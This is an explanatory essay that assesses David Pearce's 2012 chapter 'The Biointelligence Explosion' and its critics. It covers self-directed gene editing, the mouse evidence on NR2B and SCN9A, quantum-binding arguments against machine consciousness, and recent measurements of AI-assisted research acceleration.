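# David Pearce's "The Biointelligence Explosion": its arguments and its critics

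## What the chapter argues and where it appeared

In the book chapter *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the British philosopher David Pearce argues that intelligence far beyond the human level will come from people who rewrite their own genes. Many other writers on the subject expect it to come from computers that redesign themselves. Pearce expects people to use "narrow" AI (programs built for particular tasks) to help edit their genes, become more capable, and use that added capability to edit themselves better, repeating the process until they are no longer recognisably human. He calls the result full-spectrum superintelligence, meaning a mind that masters both formal reasoning and the whole range of conscious experience. He thinks digital computers cannot achieve this by themselves, because he doubts that they can ever be conscious in more than a trivial sense. Since the same people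 could edit the genes behind pain and low mood, he also expects the process to end suffering throughout the living world.

That last expectation is much older than the chapter. Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) is a manifesto for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, and he cites it in the chapter for the claim that gene editing could make unpleasant experience physically impossible. The 2012 text seems to take this older ethical programme and add a theory of runaway self-improvement as the means of carrying it out.

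### The volume and its replies

The chapter is one of twenty that Eden, Moor and colleagues collected in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book about the "technological singularity", a conjectured point after which technology will have changed human life beyond recognition. Springer released the book in April 2013 with a 2012 copyright, so citations with either year refer to the same book. Pearce's chapter is on pages 199 to 235.

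The editors were after a conjecture that evidence could refute. They put fifteen questions to economists, computer scientists, biologists, philosophers and others. What exactly does the singularity hypothesis claim? What, if anything, is accelerating? Which conditions would be enough to set off a runaway effect? Pearce's subject comes closest to the eleventh question, which asks what it means to say that technological evolution will replace biological evolution, and how different our "transhuman and posthuman descendants" will be from us. (A posthuman, in this literature, is a being that comes after humans and has left human limits behind; a transhuman is partway there.)

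The book has four parts. Part I covers arguments that machine superintelligence is probable, Part II covers concerns about what such machines would value, Part III covers posthumans, and Part IV covers sceptical views. Short replies follow all but two of the nineteen contributed chapters. Some are by people with a stake in the matter, such as Kurzweil, who answers a chapter that attacks his forecasts. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh replies to Pearce on pages 237 to 239 and doubts that anyone could control the side effects of so much editing. The book contains no rejoinder from Pearce.

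Pearce's chapter opens Part III, and the neighbouring contributors do not share his position. Randal Koene, whose chapter comes next, wants to move human minds off biology by emulating brains on other hardware, which Pearce thinks is impossible. The biologist Dennis Bray argues that a working emulation may need far more than a model of neurons and synapses. David Roden worries that superintelligent minds of any origin could discard humanity's moral inheritance.

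Pearce also co-wrote the introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses* with Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012). It uses "biointelligence explosion" as a name for the whole posthuman scenario, which gives his term more standing in the book than his argument had earned from anyone else. The book's reception was mixed. A reviewer on the blog *Bayesian Investor* found "papers of widely varying quality" and picked out a chapter from Part I as the most interesting.

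### The idea Pearce adapts

The chapter's title plays on "intelligence explosion", a phrase the British statistician I. J. Good used in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) starts from the same passage and treats the process as a kind of reinvestment, in which a mind uses its intelligence to become more intelligent.

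Yudkowsky's view differs a good deal from that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, though readers often confuse the two. In a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. A reference page on the Alignment Forum links them to Kurzweil, the novelist Vernor Vinge and Good respectively. Kurzweil argues from trend curves that technological progress has been speeding up for a long time and can be expected to do so for several more decades. By about 2045, he calculates, the accumulated change will amount to a break in human history. His forecast requires the trends to continue, but it doesn't require any single machine to do anything remarkable. Yudkowsky's view depends instead on one program being good enough at programming to improve itself, whether or not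 the trends continue.

They also disagree about what will happen to humans. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, calls Kurzweil's future "fusion", because humans get implants and eventually upload their minds into computers. He calls Good's and Yudkowsky's future "replacement", because machines improve themselves too fast for humans to matter, over months on some accounts and minutes on others.

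Pearce keeps Good's feedback loop but replaces the machine with a person. His subtitle therefore calls human beings "recursively self-improving organic robots", describing them as machines that can edit their own code.

### Descendants or successors

Pearce argues that superintelligence could belong either to our biological descendants, with rewritten genes and electronic implants, or to nonbiological successors. He grants that the successors would have advantages, because software runs far faster than genes change, can be copied without limit, works on many kinds of hardware, and is easy to edit and test.

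Pearce then withdraws much of this contrast. He writes that the line between biological and artificial may be a "false dichotomy", because people will merge with narrow AI. He predicts that chips inside the body will supply formal knowledge on demand. AI will also do much of the work of gene editing, with the editor feeding in data, simulating a proposed change, adjusting it and simulating again. Better AI will improve the edits, and the people who have been edited will then build better AI. He expects "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement".

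This concession creates a problem for Pearce. Good's loop works because the machine can do the designing itself. Pearce's loop has to keep needing a person, and the more of the design work AI takes over, the harder it is to say what the person contributes. If people contributed little, the explosion would be an ordinary AI explosion that happened to involve human bodies. Pearce answers that people contribute consciousness. However many chips they carry, the part of them that has experiences stays organic, and he thinks that part does cognitive work no digital computer can do. Much of the rest of the chapter defends that claim.

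### Why the explosion has to happen in living bodies

Germline editing changes genes in eggs, sperm or embryos, so children inherit the change, while somatic editing changes genes in a living person, who does not pass the change on. Pearce rules out designer babies as the cause of a biological explosion.

Pearce expects parents to begin by choosing among embryos using genetic tests, then add gene therapy and enhancement, and finally design the fertilised egg. Since parents will want clever and cheerful children, he thinks intelligence will rise, and so will the hedonic set-point, the level of well-being a person tends to return to after good or bad events. But each round takes a human generation, because a cleverer designer has to be born and grow up before designing anyone else. He expects the gains to be spread over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", and calls this a momentous change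 "but not a Biosingularity".

Pearce argues that somatic editing removes the wait. He predicts that later this century "biohackers" (people who experiment on their own biology, mostly outside official channels) will alter single genes in themselves, then clusters, then hundreds at a time. They will also grow new neurons from stem cells, and may even enlarge their skulls, which no longer have to fit through the birth canal. Each change is meant to make the editor better able to plan the next. Pearce contrasts this with psychoactive drugs, which wear off and whose benefits do not build on one another. Only a small fraction of participants would need to work with raw DNA code, and the rest would use user-friendly software.

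This gives some reason to think somatic editing could outpace breeding, but much less reason to expect an explosion. An explosion requires each round of editing to add enough ability to make the next round larger or quicker, and Pearce estimates neither the size of a gain nor the length of a round. He says that exponential growth "starts out almost unnoticeably, and then explodes", which is true but doesn't show that repeated editing would produce exponential growth. He also concedes that randomised trials of enhancements in long-lived humans "would take decades". This weakens his case, because decades are about as long as the generation that somatic editing was supposed to save. He answers that biohackers will not wait for trials, but they would then be making each new edit without knowing the long-term effect of the last.

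Pearce is wary of the word "singularity" too. He asks whether taking LSD, waking from a dream or the Industrial Revolution would count as one, and warns that people who talk this way risk being "not even wrong". He allows a "Biosingularity" as a metaphor for an event horizon past which unenhanced humans cannot model the future, and adds that it will feel different in ways human concepts cannot express. He then asks what empirical content that claim has, but does not answer. Raising the question is candid, but it does not give the book's editors the something falsifiable they asked for.

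### Six criteria of full-spectrum superintelligence

"Intelligence", for Pearce, is a folk concept, and the general factor that psychologists extract from IQ scores is a statistical artefact of tests bound to one culture. In its place he offers six criteria, which he describes as provisional and incomplete. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have:

1. The ability to join separately processed features, such as colour and motion, into whole objects, and to run a nearly real-time model of the surrounding world.
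2. A self, or something that does the same job, to which the intelligence can belong.
3. Social intelligence: the ability to take other minds' perspectives, including what one person believes that another hopes or fears.
4. A way of telling the important from the trivial.
5. The ability to explore, reason about and solve problems in many kinds of consciousness, among them dreaming, synaesthesia and the experience of navigating by echolocation.
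6. Formal intelligence: the rule-following, mathematical and linguistic ability that IQ tests measure.

Pearce's own label for the sixth is "autistic" intelligence, and this use of the word as a name for mindless rule-following is contested.

He then asks which of the six criteria will benefit from faster computers. "Number six, clearly," he answers, but he calls the picture for the other five "murkier". He doesn't flatly deny a benefit until later, when he argues that conventional digital computers cannot achieve phenomenal binding, the joining of features named in the first criterion.

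A reader who accepts Pearce's list of criteria has already accepted much of his conclusion. The first, second and fifth criteria, as he explains them, require conscious experience, so an unconscious machine fails them regardless of its abilities. Other contributors to the volume, which Eden and colleagues edited, use different definitions. In the second chapter, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon measure intelligence by how efficiently an agent can steer the world towards its preferences across many domains. They deliberately leave out consciousness, since a chess program can pursue its goal without it. By their definition, a machine could be far more intelligent than humanity and still fail half of Pearce's criteria. Pearce grants that "intelligence" commonly means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

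So the disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word. But Pearce also claims that a machine that experiences nothing will do badly at practical tasks, such as finding its way through an unfamiliar place or anticipating what people will do, and evidence can count for or against that claim.

### Later versions

Pearce keeps the chapter on his website, under a heading that labels it a preprint and dates it 2012. The text differs slightly from the one Springer printed. The website version calls the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 "a gamechanger", but the printed chapter does not mention CRISPR, so the website version is not evidence that Pearce foresaw it. The website version also refers to Yudkowsky's organisation as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the book uses its older name, the Singularity Institute.

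Pearce's 2020 essay, written for Steven Gouveia's collection *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is a sequel to the chapter. It summarises full-spectrum superintelligence as "Turing plus Shulgin", after the computing pioneer Alan Turing and Alexander Shulgin, a chemist who synthesised and tried psychedelic drugs. Pearce concedes that if a machine intelligence explosion is as close as some theorists claim, there is probably too little time to raise everyone's hedonic set-point first. In the same years, contributors to the EA Forum added the chapter to the further reading for *Intelligence explosion*, a reference page for the effective altruism movement.

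At Pearce's request, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a "2026 edition" of the 2012 essay. It imitates his voice and adds material on CRISPR, embryo screening and language models. Because Claude supplied the argument, the text is not evidence of how Pearce himself would respond to developments since 2012.

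## Editing one's own genes: the learning and pain example

Pearce works through only one edit in enough detail to check. A person who wants to learn faster adds an extra copy of GRIN2B, the gene for NR2B, one part of a receptor that brain cells use in forming memories. The person learns faster but also becomes more sensitive to pain, so they add a "low pain" variant of SCN9A, a gene that affects how readily pain-sensing nerves fire. Pearce describes such fixes as "makeshift". The example seems to be a small model of the process he expects, in which a person makes an improvement, corrects its side effect, and is then cleverer when choosing the next edit.

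### The learning edit

The evidence for the learning gain comes from mice that Joe Tsien's group at Princeton produced in 1999. The NMDA receptor responds when two connected brain cells are active together, which lets the brain strengthen the connection. Receptors with NR2B pass more current than receptors with a related part, NR2A, and rodents lose NR2B as they grow up. Tsien's group suspected that this loss is one reason adults remember less well than the young, so they gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene.

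Flinn (2016), in *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory*, describes the results of each test. Current through the receptor was almost identical in edited and ordinary mice until ten days of age. By day 18 it had dropped in the ordinary mice but stayed significantly higher in the edited ones. The edited mice still recognised a familiar object up to three days later, when the ordinary mice had forgotten it. When returned to a cage where they had been shocked, they froze more than ordinary mice after an hour, a day and ten days. They also unlearned the fear faster once the shocks stopped. They found a hidden platform in a pool of cloudy water sooner in the third and fourth sessions, but the ordinary mice then caught up. Leff reported in the trade publication BioWorld in 1999 that the edited mice remembered objects four to five times longer. Wang, Cui and colleagues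 (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, also found better memory in rats with extra NR2B, but Tsien was one of the colleagues, so this was not an independent check.

Leff explains that the team injected the DNA into newly fertilised eggs and designed it to switch on gradually as the mice matured. That makes it a germline edit, the kind Pearce himself considers too slow to cause an explosion. His biohacker would have to get the gene into a large number of cells in an adult brain, and the 1999 experiment doesn't show that this would make an adult cleverer.

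A follow-up by the same group in 2001 gives another reason for caution. The researchers put half the edited mice and half the ordinary mice in a box with toys, tunnels and a wheel for three hours a day over two weeks. On the fear tests, according to Flinn, the ordinary mice improved to the level of the edited mice, which didn't improve. On object recognition, the hardest task, both groups improved. Ordinary mice from the box matched edited mice that had stayed in standard cages, and edited mice from the box did best. Time in the box raised NR2B in ordinary mice by 250%.

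Laboratory mice live in bare cages, so the edit may partly have made up for a lack of stimulation, and a human volunteer who reads and has a job might gain less from it. Pearce's loop also needs improvements to build on one another, but in these mice the benefits of the edit and the enriched box added up on only one kind of task.

Taking the same edit further may not help either. Brains learn by weakening some connections as well as strengthening others. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning* compares several related edits and reports that stronger connections went with better memory only when the ability to weaken connections stayed intact. In one line of mice, connections strengthened more than normal but lost some of their ability to weaken, and memory was worse. Mice with extra NR2A, a close relative of NR2B, also had poor long-term memory.

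### The pain edit

Pearce's claim about pain is roughly right but too broad. In *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) found that mice with extra NR2B behaved like ordinary mice in tests of acute pain, but differed after injections of irritants that cause inflammation. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that after formalin the difference appeared in the last phase of the response, and that after a longer-lasting irritant the edited mice were more sensitive to touch one and three days later. So the biohacker would probably feel a pinprick as before and suffer more from an inflamed joint. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* reports that drugs that block NR2B reduce this lasting kind of pain in animals, which supports Pearce's view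 that the same receptor serves both learning and pain.

Pearce's correction goes into the nerve cells that carry pain signals in from the body, but the extra pain arises in the forebrain. Wei and colleagues found the additional NR2B in two pain-related areas there and none in the spinal cord. The correction might still help, since the overreacting brain would receive fewer pain signals. But it would also dull acute pain, which the learning edit did not affect and which people need in order to avoid injury.

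People need a working SCN9A gene to feel pain and protect themselves from injury. It encodes a channel that amplifies weak signals in pain-sensing nerves. In 2006 geneticists reported that mutations disabling the gene had left members of three families from northern Pakistan unable to feel any pain. The children had bitten their lips and tongues and broken bones without noticing. One boy, a street performer who put knives through his arms, died before he was fourteen after jumping off a roof. In 2011 researchers reported that people with such mutations also cannot smell anything, because cells in the nose use the same channel. Pearce mentions the loss of pain in one sentence and doesn't mention smell.

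Pearce proposes using a milder variant of SCN9A, only in pain-sensing cells, rather than disabling the gene. This might spare the sense of smell if someone could deliver the variant that precisely. But in this second edit, his biohacker works by "inserting and then over-expressing" the low-pain variant, which is odd. If losing the channel that the gene encodes abolishes pain, then the channel promotes pain, and a person who adds even a weak version still has all their normal channels. Unless the new version interferes with the old ones, the edit would do nothing useful or would increase pain. Pearce, who still calls SCN9A "the volume knob for pain" on his website, HedWeb, could easily fix the example by having the biohacker replace or quieten the existing gene.

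### Simulation in place of trials

Pearce expects difficulties like these. He writes that the factors to consider "soon snowball" as edits accumulate, but that the biohacker will have "heavy-duty computer software to help". His editing loop depends on this software to simulate each edit before the person makes it.

The simulation has to be very good because little else would catch an error. Pearce doubts that controlled trials could work even if biohackers had decades to run them, since everyone except identical twins is genetically unique and even twins differ in which genes are active. He also expects ethics committees to refuse most proposals. "But that's the point of biohacking," he writes, and he compares people who edit without approval to users who prefer open-source software over a corporation's operating system. He accepts that accidents and personal tragedies will "most probably"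 happen at first, and adds that ordinary reproduction is an unpoliced genetic experiment too.

The point about uniqueness seems to count against Pearce. Medical trials cope with genetic differences by comparing large groups. A biohacker who edits one body and feels sharper has no comparison group, and can't tell a real gain from the effect of enthusiasm. The analogy with reproduction is also weaker than it looks, because a child mostly inherits variants that its parents have already lived with, while extra NR2B in a human brain would be new.

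### Nourbakhsh's reply

The roboticist Nourbakhsh criticizes Pearce's reliance on the simulator. To test an edit before making it, the software would have to simulate a whole human being in a world and show how the edited version behaves. Nourbakhsh calls this the "Everything Engine" and says it would require a separate breakthrough, because faster computers of the familiar kind will not produce it. Pearce's biological explosion would therefore depend on a computing explosion happening first. Nourbakhsh thinks machine superintelligence needs the same engine, since a machine would have to reason about the consequences of every possible action.

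He then argues that testing would fail even with good tools. Toyota employed engineers to make sure that brakes never fail, but they missed a fault in the Prius that appeared only when a particular vibration coincided with a particular combination of brakes, sensors and software. Engineers cannot test every state of a complex system, and a human body has far more states than a car. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of edits. Pearce imagines editing "hundreds" of genes, and three hundred edited genes make 44,850 pairs.

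Nourbakhsh's last technical objection comes from his own field, robotics. In the 1980s roboticists tried to build robots in layers, getting simple behaviours to work, fixing them in place, and adding more complicated ones on top. The second layer caused errors in the first. By the fourth, the side effects had overwhelmed the original engineering and the money ran out. Nourbakhsh expects biohackers to have the same problem, spending their time undoing earlier edits and producing many mediocre results long before anything valuable. Pearce's own example already fits this pattern, since its second edit is there only to repair the first.

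Nourbakhsh also asks who would own the tools biohackers would need to debug part of a brain without losing consciousness, or to return to an earlier genome in a panic. He expects biohackers to be "financially enslaved" to the companies that sell these tools, and imagines a firm offering a discount to customers whose edited genome makes them praise a brand of root beer at parties. He thinks belief in either singularity is a matter of faith, since believers excuse the lack of early results by trusting that a sudden break will change the rules.

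The chapter answers some of this. Pearce acknowledges the accidents, advises leaving the genes that keep cells running alone for now, and expects open-source tools, though he doesn't say who would build and maintain them. He, too, is wary of the word "singularity". As for the simulator, he only hopes that quantum computers will test-run edits, which is the kind of breakthrough Nourbakhsh says Pearce is relying on. His only answer to compounding side effects and the limits of testing is that the software will be good.

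Nourbakhsh overstates the need to simulate a body to predict the effects of a genetic edit. Sometimes other people already carry the same variant, and doctors can see how they fare. Such evidence supports Pearce's case for modest improvements, including some low-pain variants, but not for a posthuman mind, which by definition nobody has yet had.

### How fast the loop could run

Even if every edit worked, the result might not be an explosion, because the speed of improvement also depends on how long each cycle takes. Pearce gives no figure for the gain per cycle, but suppose each one makes a person 5% better at designing edits. After *n* cycles their ability is 1.05ⁿ times what it was, so it doubles in about 14 cycles. That takes about 28 years if each cycle lasts two years, or 14 weeks if each lasts a week.

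Both of these are steady exponential growth, like compound interest. Growth turns explosive only if the cycles get shorter or the gain per cycle gets larger. For example, if a two-year cycle halved each time ability doubled, the first doubling would take about 21 years, the next about ten and a half, and the next about five, and ability would pass any finite level before year 42.

Better AI could shorten the time a person spends designing an edit, but it could do less to shorten the time brain cells take to respond to a new gene, or the time the person must live with it before knowing whether it has done harm. If those steps take at least a year and each cycle raises ability by 5%, ability would take at least 14 years to double. Larger gains per cycle would shorten the doubling time, but the mouse experiments show no sign of them.

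Changes to software don't have to wait for a body, and researchers have begun to measure how fast software improves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a measure of the error the company's models make when predicting text, before any later training. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, plotted this error for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster.

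This is an acceleration, but it might not come from AI improving AI. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. That would produce the same bend in the curve as AI improving AI would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite coming out almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

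In another study, which looked for the loop more directly, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the researchers tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

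It is still unclear whether the software loop will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the key question is whether the loop can keep accelerating without more computing power, and he regards the findings as moderate evidence that it can. But AI systems are already helping to build their successors, whereas no one has completed even one cycle of Pearce's loop by editing their own genes, becoming more capable as a result, and using that capability to design another edit.

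### Gene editing in 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to Pearce's personal editing so far is a treatment that doctors in Philadelphia gave in 2025 to a baby with a rare and often fatal liver disorder. They used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands, and designed the treatment for that one child in about six months. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes the baby as cured. The case supports Pearce on speed, and the treatment did not require an Everything Engine. But the doctors were correcting a known mutation, so they knew what the right letter was. Someone trying to improve a healthy brain does not have that advantage, and the brain is much harder to reach than the liver.

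In June 2026 two teams reported base editing in human embryos. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University changed three genes, one that affects cholesterol and two that affect blood disorders. All the changes imitated harmless or protective variants that some people already carry. Moran reports in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* that the method avoids the chromosome damage that the older CRISPR technique causes in embryos. But according to *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑* (2026), in the newspaper China Science Daily (中国科学报), some cells in an embryo took the edit and others did not, and too much of the editing material stopped cells from dividing. Egli says the technique is far from clinical use and firmly opposes using it for enhancement. One of the paper's authors works for Nucleus Genomics, a company that already sells predictions of IQ. Its chief executive sees embryo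 editing as a natural next step, though not an imminent one.

The other team, under Kathy Niakan at Cambridge, edited embryos for research and kept them for about a week. *人类胚胎又进行基因编辑* (王, 2026) describes how they disabled a gene called NANOG. Mouse embryos without this gene cannot form a yolk sac. The human embryos could still make the cells that lead to one, but failed to form the cells that become the body. An edit copied from mice, like the one Pearce's biohacker plans, may therefore have different effects in humans.

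Parents who want to use genetics to raise a child's intelligence can at present only choose among embryos. The 2026 edition of the chapter, written by Claude and available on HedWeb, gives a second-hand figure from late 2025 that genetic scores explain 16% of the variation in cognitive ability. By a rough calculation, a child from the highest-scoring of five embryos would be expected to have an IQ about 5 points above the average for the five, if the score works as well between siblings as between strangers. Parents could make this choice once a generation.

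Adults have tried to enhance themselves by editing their own genes, with little success. During a talk in 2017, the biohacker Josiah Zayner injected his arm with DNA meant to disable a gene that limits muscle growth. The injection had no visible effect, and he later warned that someone would get hurt.

Pearce also predicted that personal genotyping and home gene-editing kits would both cost a trivial amount "by the end of the next decade", presumably 2029. He was proved right about genotyping almost at once, when 23andMe cut its price to $99 in December 2012, before the book came out. Zayner's company sells editing kits for under $200, but buyers use them to edit bacteria.

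## Why Pearce thinks digital computers cannot have minds

### Echolocation and the blind tribe

Bats find their way by echolocation, calling out and listening to the echoes. Pearce imagines a species of superintelligent bats with hands, language and advanced science, and asks how humans could understand them. A person could wear a sonar device that turned echoes into pictures or sounds, but would only be seeing or hearing in the usual way. Pearce thinks that to grasp concepts built on the experience of echolocating, people would have to give themselves nerve cells like a bat's and then compare their experiences. The example comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, and Pearce added the biological engineering.

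Pearce makes the same point with a fable about a tribe of excellent reasoners who are all blind from birth. One member takes a drug that causes visual experiences and is convinced that they matter. Sighted readers know that vision matters, but nobody in the tribe has working eyes, so the visions correspond to nothing in their surroundings and the drug-taker sounds psychotic. Better logic would not help the others understand, because they lack the basic concepts needed to reason about vision.

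Pearce thinks humans are in the same position as the tribe with respect to a huge number of possible kinds of experience, perhaps more than millions. A digital computer would be worse off, because on his view it experiences nothing. "Sentience is literally inconceivable to a digital zombie," he writes in his 2020 essay. A zombie here is a system that behaves intelligently but has no experiences.

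The fable is persuasive about what the blind tribe cannot experience, but much less so about what it cannot do. With a light meter, the tribe could discover light, measure it, and predict what a sighted visitor could report from across a valley. Some blind people already navigate by the echoes of their tongue clicks, without gene editing. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale found in 2011 that these echoes activated visual areas of the brain in two expert echolocators. A submarine's sonar also locates objects by echo, presumably without experiencing anything.

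Pearce expects a sceptic to ask why exotic experiences should matter to intelligence when most of them track nothing in the outside world. He answers that if mental states are physical states, then experience is part of the world, and an agent that can never investigate it has a serious gap in its knowledge. That seems fair, but it counts against computers only if they have no experience. Pearce needs a separate argument for that, because the examples of the bats and the tribe cannot establish it.

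### The binding argument

Different groups of brain cells respond to colour and motion, yet a person sees one red ball rolling past. How the brain achieves this phenomenal binding is called the binding problem. Pearce's argument from it runs roughly as follows:

1. A conscious mind is unified. Someone watching the ball has one experience of one ball.
2. A collection of classical parts, each with its own definite state, is not unified, however much the parts signal to one another.
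3. Brains do produce unified minds, so they must use quantum coherence. This allows a system to be in a combination of several possible states, called a superposition, which physically counts as a single state.
4. Digital computers work by means of classical parts.
5. So digital computers do not have minds.

To support the claim about classical parts, Pearce argues that 1.3 billion Chinese people would not become a single subject of experience however closely they were connected. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, he adds that if many people felt a pinprick at the same moment, no giant mind in agony would appear. He concludes that brain cells firing in step could not produce a unified mind either, though neuroscientists commonly suggest that they do.

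Pearce's argument also assumes that the stuff physics describes is itself made of experience, so that even a very brief quantum state feels like something. Without this metaphysical premise, quantum coherence might explain why a brain state is unified, but not why anyone experiences it.

I find it hard to see how anyone could establish the claim about classical parts, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

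In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Tegmark (1999) denies that there is a binding problem. He thinks a thought is a pattern spread across many neurons, much as a guitar string vibrates as a whole although it consists of small pieces. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński reply in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* that "the string vibrates as a whole" is only a convenient description, since at a fine enough scale each piece just pulls on the next. They have a point, because a pattern that looks whole to an observer need not be whole from the inside. But this shows at most that nobody has a good classical explanation, not that the quantum one is right. Pearce himself writes "In short, we don't know" when he asks how brains solve the problem.

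The quantum explanation has gaps too. A rolling red ball makes colour cells and motion cells fire together, whereas a superposition combines alternatives, such as a cell both firing and not firing. It isn't obvious why a combination of alternatives should feel like a combination of features. Computer chips also obey quantum physics, and their parts presumably pass through very brief superpositions, so Pearce has to explain why only the brain's superpositions make a mind. He suggests that natural selection has shaped them to match things worth noticing, but that claim would need evidence.

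### How long a quantum state lasts in the brain

The best-known objection is decoherence, the loss of a superposition through contact with the surroundings. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would therefore have a million ions on both sides of the membrane at once, and a single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to destroy that. If there are *N* ions and each has Λ collisions a second, the superposition lasts for about

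τ ≈ 1 / (*N* × Λ)

Tegmark's estimates imply roughly 10¹⁴ collisions per ion per second, so with a million ions τ is about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

Tegmark also calculated how long superpositions would last in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that consciousness arises there. Tegmark's result was about 10⁻¹³ seconds, ten billion times shorter than a nerve impulse lasting a millisecond. Pearce quotes this figure in the chapter as if it covered brain states in general. But his theory needs superpositions of whole neurons, and Tegmark's figures for those are 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, at least a million times shorter.

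Hagan and colleagues replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model of microtubules. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, the two superposed positions are much closer together than Tegmark assumed. After correcting for this and for the electrical properties of the protein, they calculated that the superpositions would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. A gel that forms around the tubes might extend that to between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula wrongly makes superpositions shorter-lived at lower temperatures, though *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) finds a mistake in their treatment of temperature. Their reply does not help Pearce's case, because they agree with Tegmark that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely.

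Pearce accepts Tegmark's numbers but rejects his conclusion. In *David Pearce on the "Schrodinger's Neurons Conjecture"* (2016), he concedes that decoherence is why almost no scientifically informed person would take his idea seriously. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, he proposes that the mind is a rapid series of quantum states, between 10¹³ and 10²⁰ or more a second, that seems continuous, as a film does. On this view, signals from the senses only select which states occur, so the brain doesn't need to detect anything that quickly. In dreams, the brain produces the states without that guidance.

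This answer may save the claim about consciousness, but it weakens the claim that quantum states are useful. In 10⁻²⁰ seconds light travels about three trillionths of a metre, a small fraction of an atom's width. Nothing could pass between a colour cell and a motion cell in that time, so ordinary nerve impulses would have to coordinate them beforehand. If nerve impulses select the right quantum state, they already carry the information about the ball, and it is unclear what the quantum state adds to a person's ability to catch it.

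### The proposed experiment

Pearce proposes an experimental test of his conjecture. He wants researchers to use interferometry, which detects superpositions by the interference patterns they produce, on networks of neurons grown in a dish. He predicts that the patterns will match the structure of experienced objects. If the patterns are noise, or if they match a chair no better than they match a hippopotamus, his conjecture is false.

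Nobody appears to have run this test. On his website, Pearce (2026) still leaves it to "tomorrow's" interferometry. Physicists have mostly done such experiments on isolated molecules in a vacuum, not on warm, wet tissue. Neurons in a dish also cannot report what they experience, so the experimenters would have to infer the experience they were trying to match to the physical result.

Other researchers are pursuing related ideas. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* proposes that experience arises whenever a superposition forms, and that entanglement, a quantum link between separate particles, solves the binding problem. It outlines experiments in quantum biology. Positive results would make Pearce's general approach more credible but would not confirm his version. This is still a minority field, and Scientific American's *Experiments Prepare to Test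 Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness* notes that the scientific community has never taken up Penrose and Hameroff's ideas.

### Functionalists and biologists

Many philosophers and AI researchers reject the idea that minds need a particular material. Functionalists define a mental state by how it responds to inputs, affects other states and produces behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a version of this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals. The person still behaves normally and insists that colours look vivid. Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience would be fading without their noticing.

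Koene's chapter on brain emulation presents an engineering plan based on functionalism. He calls the result a substrate-independent mind and expects the necessary projects to take a few decades. Pearce predicts that such emulations will fail, and that one running on a classical computer would have "no more phenomenal unity than a rock". If an emulation behaved like the original person, Pearce would be wrong about what emulations can do, but he could still deny that it was conscious.

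Bray's doubts about emulation partly support Pearce's view that the biological details matter. His chapter stresses how much goes on inside each neuron, where networks of proteins respond to signals and change with experience. But these details are chemical, and nothing in ordinary biochemistry stops a computer from simulating them, given enough data and computing power. Neither Koene nor Bray was replying to Pearce.

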